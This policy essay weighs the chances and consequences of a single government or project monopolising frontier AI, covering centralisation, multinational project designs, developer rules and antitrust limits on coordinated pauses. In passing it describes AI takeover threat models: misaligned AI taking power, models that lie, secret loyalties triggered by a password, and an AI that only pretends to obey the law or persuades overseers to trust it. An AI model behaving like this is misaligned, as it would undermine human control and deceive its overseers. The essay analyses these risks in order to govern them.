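Foreign developers are the largest obstacle, because no American law can make them stop. The worked example's 0.2 chance of a government monopoly might break down as follows, again with illustrative numbers. The chance that the United States controls all its own frontier developers at the critical time is 0.4. If it does, the chance that no foreign developer can build frontier AI is 0.45. Multiplying these gives a 0.18 chance of an American monopoly, and the remaining 0.02 is the chance that China or some other government holds one.

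Someone who counts a country six months behind as still able to build frontier AI might lower the 0.45 to 0.2. The chance of a government monopoly then falls to 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.10. Keeping the 0.45 but halving the chance that the United States takes control of its developers gives 0.11. A common mistake is to estimate only the chance of a US takeover and leave out whether other countries could still build frontier AI.

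Foreign suppliers also have some power, but the Netherlands and Taiwan both depend on the United States for security, and a threat to withhold equipment or chips would have little effect on a project formed in an emergency.

Courts are a serious obstacle to a permanent takeover but could do little to stop a short intervention. Anthropic's models were back before a typical lawsuit could have finished. If a few months at the critical time were enough to gain a decisive lead, a takeover might last long enough even if judges later ruled it unlawful. Congress could also authorise a takeover in advance.

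Staff can resign, and the government can't easily replace them. The ordinary federal pay scale stops below $200,000, far less than even junior researchers earn at OpenAI and Anthropic. The government could avoid this limit by paying contractors, as it does at most of its nuclear laboratories. Restrictions based on nationality would be a harder problem. Rozenshtein warns that barring foreign staff from a model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it, and would make it difficult for American companies to recruit abroad. Researchers who left might join a foreign developer.

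The companies' political influence seems to affect the terms of government control more than whether it happens. Industry objections helped cut the access period in the June order from 90 days to 30, but they did not prevent the letter to Anthropic. Some companies also support giving the government limited powers. Days before that letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to be able to block unacceptably dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism.

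### Signs of a real move towards monopoly

An event is strong evidence of a coming monopoly only if it would be unlikely if no monopoly were coming. Suppose release licensing has a 0.8 chance of appearing beforehand if the United States is going to gain control of its developers, and a 0.5 chance if it isn't. Seeing licensing would then raise the 0.4 chance of US control to 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.30), or about 0.52. If a ban on private training runs has a 0.3 chance of appearing in the first case and a 0.02 chance in the second, seeing one would raise the 0.4 to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.012), or about 0.91.

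With the other inputs unchanged, the licensing seen in mid-2026 would raise the chance of a government monopoly from 0.20 to 0.25, and the total chance of a single decisive AI from 0.088 to about 0.096. A ban on private training runs would more than double the chance of a government monopoly, to 0.43.

These events would be similarly strong evidence:

- The government puts several developers' training compute under one manager.
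- Officials order a developer to hand over its weights or research code to a government laboratory or a competitor.
- Everyone who works on frontier training needs a clearance, and staff need permission to change employers.
- The government approves training runs at one developer and repeatedly refuses them at the rest.

To judge whether a government is moving toward sole control of AI development, observers should look mainly at actions that affect who can build the next model. They should give much less weight to testing before release, small government shareholdings and speeches about a new Manhattan Project, because these are compatible with several independent developers.

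A government might keep the first steps secret, as it has kept the framework for early access, but some effects would be hard to hide. Several developers might stop announcing new models at about the same time, well-known researchers might move to the same site, or cloud companies might cancel large contracts without explanation. Rival governments would probably notice such changes before the public did. During the Second World War, for example, a Soviet physicist noticed that familiar names had disappeared from American journals.

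## What one project instead of several would change

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is the fullest comparison of having one project with having several. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any mental work as well as people can.) They define centralising as leaving only one Western project that does pretraining, either by merging the existing projects or by closing all but the leader. Five developers that need government approval for every training run still count as five projects. The government might have a monopoly on AI development in either case, but with five projects, other domestic frontier AI systems could restrain the strongest one.

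### Racing

Merging the American developers would remove much of the pressure to release models early and neglect safety, but Hadshar and Davidson expect the effect to be smaller than it first appears, because teams inside one project might still compete and regulation could restrain the companies if they stayed separate. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

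One reader who commented on a copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project* saw little sign of such a race to the top. The reader said several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and customers, including the reader, used them anyway because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this counted against his view, but doubted that a typical government project would do much better.

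Merging the American projects into one could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling American compute might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time for a pause later. But China might merge its own developers in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the chip supply. It might also be politically hard to stop a project founded to beat China, however far ahead it was.

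A merger could slow American progress as well. In the discussion, John Wentworth compares a merger to fusion research, where supporters of one type of large reactor won most government funding for about half a century. He thinks this kept researchers from finding better designs. Another reader replied that fusion was difficult because it needed better magnets and electronics, and that this difficulty probably caused the centralisation. If Wentworth is right, a merger would leave more time for safety work, but the United States could lose its lead.

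### Security against theft

A single project would give thieves fewer security systems to attack and could use the government's best protection. In one reader's invented example, thieves have a 50% chance of stealing a model from a single project, or a 33% chance against each of three projects. With three projects, their chance of stealing at least one model is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. The chance against each would have to fall to 21% for three projects to be as safe as one. This assumes that each theft attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the projects share software and suppliers, one flaw may expose them all, and the advantage of a single project shrinks.

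Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to attract earlier and more serious attacks. It might also employ more people than the companies it replaced, which would give spies more people to recruit. For example, three companies with 100 employees each might become a national project with 1,000. A reader objected that the incentive to steal a model depends on what it can do, regardless of who built it. Hadshar and Davidson replied that if the American government decided to put all its resources into AI, that decision would itself convince China that AI was worth stealing. One of them also thought the government could protect two to five projects almost as well as one.

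They conclude that centralising would protect models better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill and a strong motive to steal them. Good security has a mixed effect on the chance of a single decisive AI. It keeps dangerous models from criminals, but it also stops rivals from catching up with the leader by stealing its models.

### Concentration of power

A single project would have more resources than any one of several competing projects would, and fewer people outside it would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. It would probably also work more closely with the government, since the president and other officials can pay close attention to only a few projects. It could charge monopoly prices for weaker models while keeping its best AI for itself.

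Careful design could limit this power. For example, the government might let many companies sell the project's models, and bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But leaders could later reverse these rules, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive.

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively judge centralisation harmful because of this concentration of power. They expect China's response to cancel much of the benefit for racing and security. They are very unsure, and their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone with a much higher figure might reach the opposite conclusion because, as one reader pointed out, it matters less which people hold power if the AI is going to take it from them.

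That objection matters here because much of the harm they fear comes from human dictatorship, not from a single decisive AI. Their case still applies in one respect, since a lone project's AI would face no domestic rival of similar strength.

How well a project is run may matter more than how many projects there are. Suppose a well-run single project has a 0.5 chance of gaining a decisive lead and that, if it does, there is a 0.1 chance that one AI ends up holding that lead. The chance of a single decisive AI is then 0.05. For several careless developers, the figures might be 0.2 and 0.5, which give 0.10. A careless single project, at 0.5 and 0.5, would be worst, at 0.25. A government too incompetent to run one project well would probably also regulate several badly.

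### One bad AI or one good one

The best argument for a single project, made by a reader in the discussion, compares building an AI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are safe AIs and others are dangerous ones. If each project has a 5% chance of building a dangerous AI, five independent projects have a 23% chance of building at least one. The reader thinks attack is easier than defence, so a safe AI built three months before a dangerous one would offer little protection. A single project could inspect each new AI, use the safe ones for alignment research, and build nothing stronger until the risk had fallen. A single project would also be easier to pause, because fewer people would have to agree.

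Davidson replied that one responsible developer might save all the others. It could share a solution to alignment, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to AI that seeks power. It could also show that careful development is commercially viable, which would leave the others no excuse for not being careful. He would rather have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than one project with a 40% chance of solving it.

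Suppose each project independently has a 40% chance of building a safe AI. With five projects, there is a 92% chance that at least one AI is safe, but only a 1% chance that all five are. Five projects are then better than one if safe AIs contain dangerous ones more than about 43% of the time. If each project instead has a 95% chance of building a safe AI, safe AIs must contain dangerous ones more than about 78% of the time, because extra projects now mostly add chances of failure. Developers that use similar methods are likely to fail together, which makes the number of projects less important.

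Davidson thought that with the AI that existed then, a good developer would probably outweigh a bad one, but that the opposite could easily become true once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. In a later comment he wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six. That seems a sensible compromise, although no country has a way to keep the number at two.

### Designs for a single project

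Several proposals try to keep the benefits of a single project without its dangers, while others accept multiple developers and try to make that safer. The table shows how each proposal would affect the steps from a monopoly to a decisive lead, and then to one AI holding that lead.

| Design | Makes less likely | Makes more likely | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational project with weighted votes | One country directing the AI alone | A monopoly, and so a decisive lead | A member can run the newest model without the others |
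| Allied partnership led by the United States | A careless race among allies | A monopoly under American influence | Allies hear of major decisions afterwards |
| Exclusive world consortium | A rushed AI with unintended goals | A worldwide monopoly | Large chip purchases that nobody can explain |
| One body trains, many companies adapt and sell | All copies acting as one AI | A monopoly on training | The body uses much stronger AI than it supplies |
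| Duty to sell models used internally | A decisive lead | Wider access to dangerous AI | Staff use a model that customers can't buy |
| AI trained to obey the law | An AI secretly loyal to an executive | Government control through new laws | The AI breaks the law when an executive asks |
| Joint slowdown | A fast-growing lead, rushed AI | A protected group of existing companies | One developer's training continues |

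Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, published in January 2026, is the most detailed of these plans. The philosopher Will MacAskill based it on Intelsat, an organisation that governments founded in 1964 to own a global satellite network. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, could join later. Members would ban frontier training outside the project.

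The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what limits to put on its goals, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the founders' agreement. It also reserves 23% of the shares for later investors, including companies, whose shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all of these and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5% of the votes, enough under the draft to make every major decision alone.

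The physical safeguards seem stronger than the voting rules. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder would have switches that could disable the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that no country could use them alone. These measures would protect against a president who wanted to seize the AI, but much less against an AI that persuaded all the members to trust it. MacAskill also admits that the United States might refuse the switches. In that case, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

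The plan's deadline for members to agree on permanent rules may be too late: five years after building AGI, or 2045 if that comes sooner. If a lead becomes decisive within months of AI taking over AI research, the temporary rules will apply throughout the critical period. Intelsat's members replaced their interim rules in 1973, but by then no member had gained the power to ignore the others.

MacAskill tentatively favours such a project because it could slow down during an intelligence explosion while making it harder for one country to become a dictatorship. He worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. He has also become less sure of the idea since he first wrote it down, partly because he now thinks an acceleration driven by software alone may be fairly mild. METR's later findings at Anthropic weaken that reason somewhat.

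In 2025, Haydn Belfield proposed that the United States, its allies and private companies form a partnership to train frontier AI models. Countries without approved AI regulation could not import advanced chips, which would give governments a reason to cooperate. The plan would spread control more widely than a purely American project. But China might see little difference between an American monopoly and an allied one, so the danger of sabotage or attack would remain.

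In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other such work but allow narrower AI systems. If China joined, MAGIC could end the race between countries, which no American regulator can do. Hadshar and Davidson think there is probably a stronger case for merging American and Chinese projects than for merging only American ones, but that the two governments are very unlikely to agree. Readers also doubted that a shared project could stop its members' spies from passing everything to secret national projects. MAGIC would create the most complete monopoly of all these plans, so its results would depend almost entirely on how its members governed it and whether they could detect cheating.

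Another design limits what the single project may do. One body would train the base model and test it for catastrophic risks. More than five companies would then adapt it for different uses and compete to sell it. The body would not be allowed to charge monopoly prices or use its AI for political lobbying. Copies with different owners and different further training would be less likely to act as one AI, although a hidden flaw in the base model could affect them all.

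In the version described in the discussion, the body could also train AI agents for its own research. This is the plan's main weakness, because those agents might become far stronger than any model the companies receive. An outside inspector should regularly compare the body's best internal system with the newest model it has supplied, and the law should limit the gap in capability.

### Rules for several developers

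Cotra would leave development to several companies and proposes two rules for them, with an outside body to check compliance. The first would require each company to sell any model it uses internally, which would help other companies keep up with the leader's research.

A company could get around this rule by charging a huge price or limiting each customer to a few requests. To work, the rule would need to cap the price or reserve a share of the computing power for customers. It would also need an exception for models too dangerous to sell to everyone. The company might have to supply those models only to the government and other vetted developers, which would preserve most of the benefit.

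Hadshar and Davidson suggest a related measure for when one company gets far ahead. The leader would have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If it grows tenfold in a year, the shared models are about a year old, and today's closest rivals would gain nothing from them. If it grows tenfold in a month, they are about a month old. The measure would have little effect in normal times but become much stricter in a fast takeoff, which is when it would be most useful. The drawback is that more organisations would hold weights that someone could steal.

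Cotra's second rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them otherwise. A tester could make the same illegal request while posing as a customer, an executive and a government official, and check that the AI refused each time. Such tests might miss a secret loyalty that appears only when someone enters a password, so inspectors would also need to see training records.

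The rule that AI must obey the law deals mainly with people who misuse obedient AI. If training produced goals that nobody intended, an AI might only pretend to obey the law. A government that could rewrite the law would gain power over every model at once. One reader of Cotra's essay thought that partial or full nationalisation was more likely than a takeover by a company, and that the executive branch would choose the AI's goals. In that case, the rule would help only if courts could still hold the president to the law.

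### Slowing down together

Companies could also agree to slow down, but American antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer may pause on its own, but promising to pause if its rivals do could be illegal. Felstead (2026) raised this problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify.

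The question became urgent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development and said that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety talks. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes what followed. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers sued the three companies and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs cite the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk.

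OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 29 September, leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. Congress provided no legal protection, although senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

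Critics suspected the companies of trying to protect their position. The administration dismissed their request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown could keep the leading companies ahead, especially if they also agreed on standards that newcomers could not afford to meet. That doesn't show that the companies' safety concerns are insincere, and the lawsuit doesn't allege that they are.

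Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, though many wanted guidance from the authorities. One form of guidance is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. A favorable letter would reassure companies about government action, but consumers could still sue. One expert doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' safety arguments for a ban on competitive bidding.

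Companies probably have more freedom to share safety research than to agree on how fast to develop AI. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing antitrust law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Shared research could make each developer's AI safer, but it would do little to stop one of them from developing AI faster than the others.

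An agreement on pace also needs verification. Suppose three equally advanced developers promise to pause for six months, but one secretly keeps training. It could end the pause six months ahead, about three times the gap between the leading American companies in early 2026. The pause would then have created the kind of lead it was meant to prevent. Inspectors would need to see how each company uses its chips, because a company could stop releasing models to the public and still keep training.

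Legislation could avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law don't need an agreement with one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. If the leader and an American follower each wait 90 days on reaching the same level, the gap between them stays the same in months. A Chinese developer outside the law would gain about three months each time. If it started seven months behind, it would be four months behind after one wait and ahead after three.
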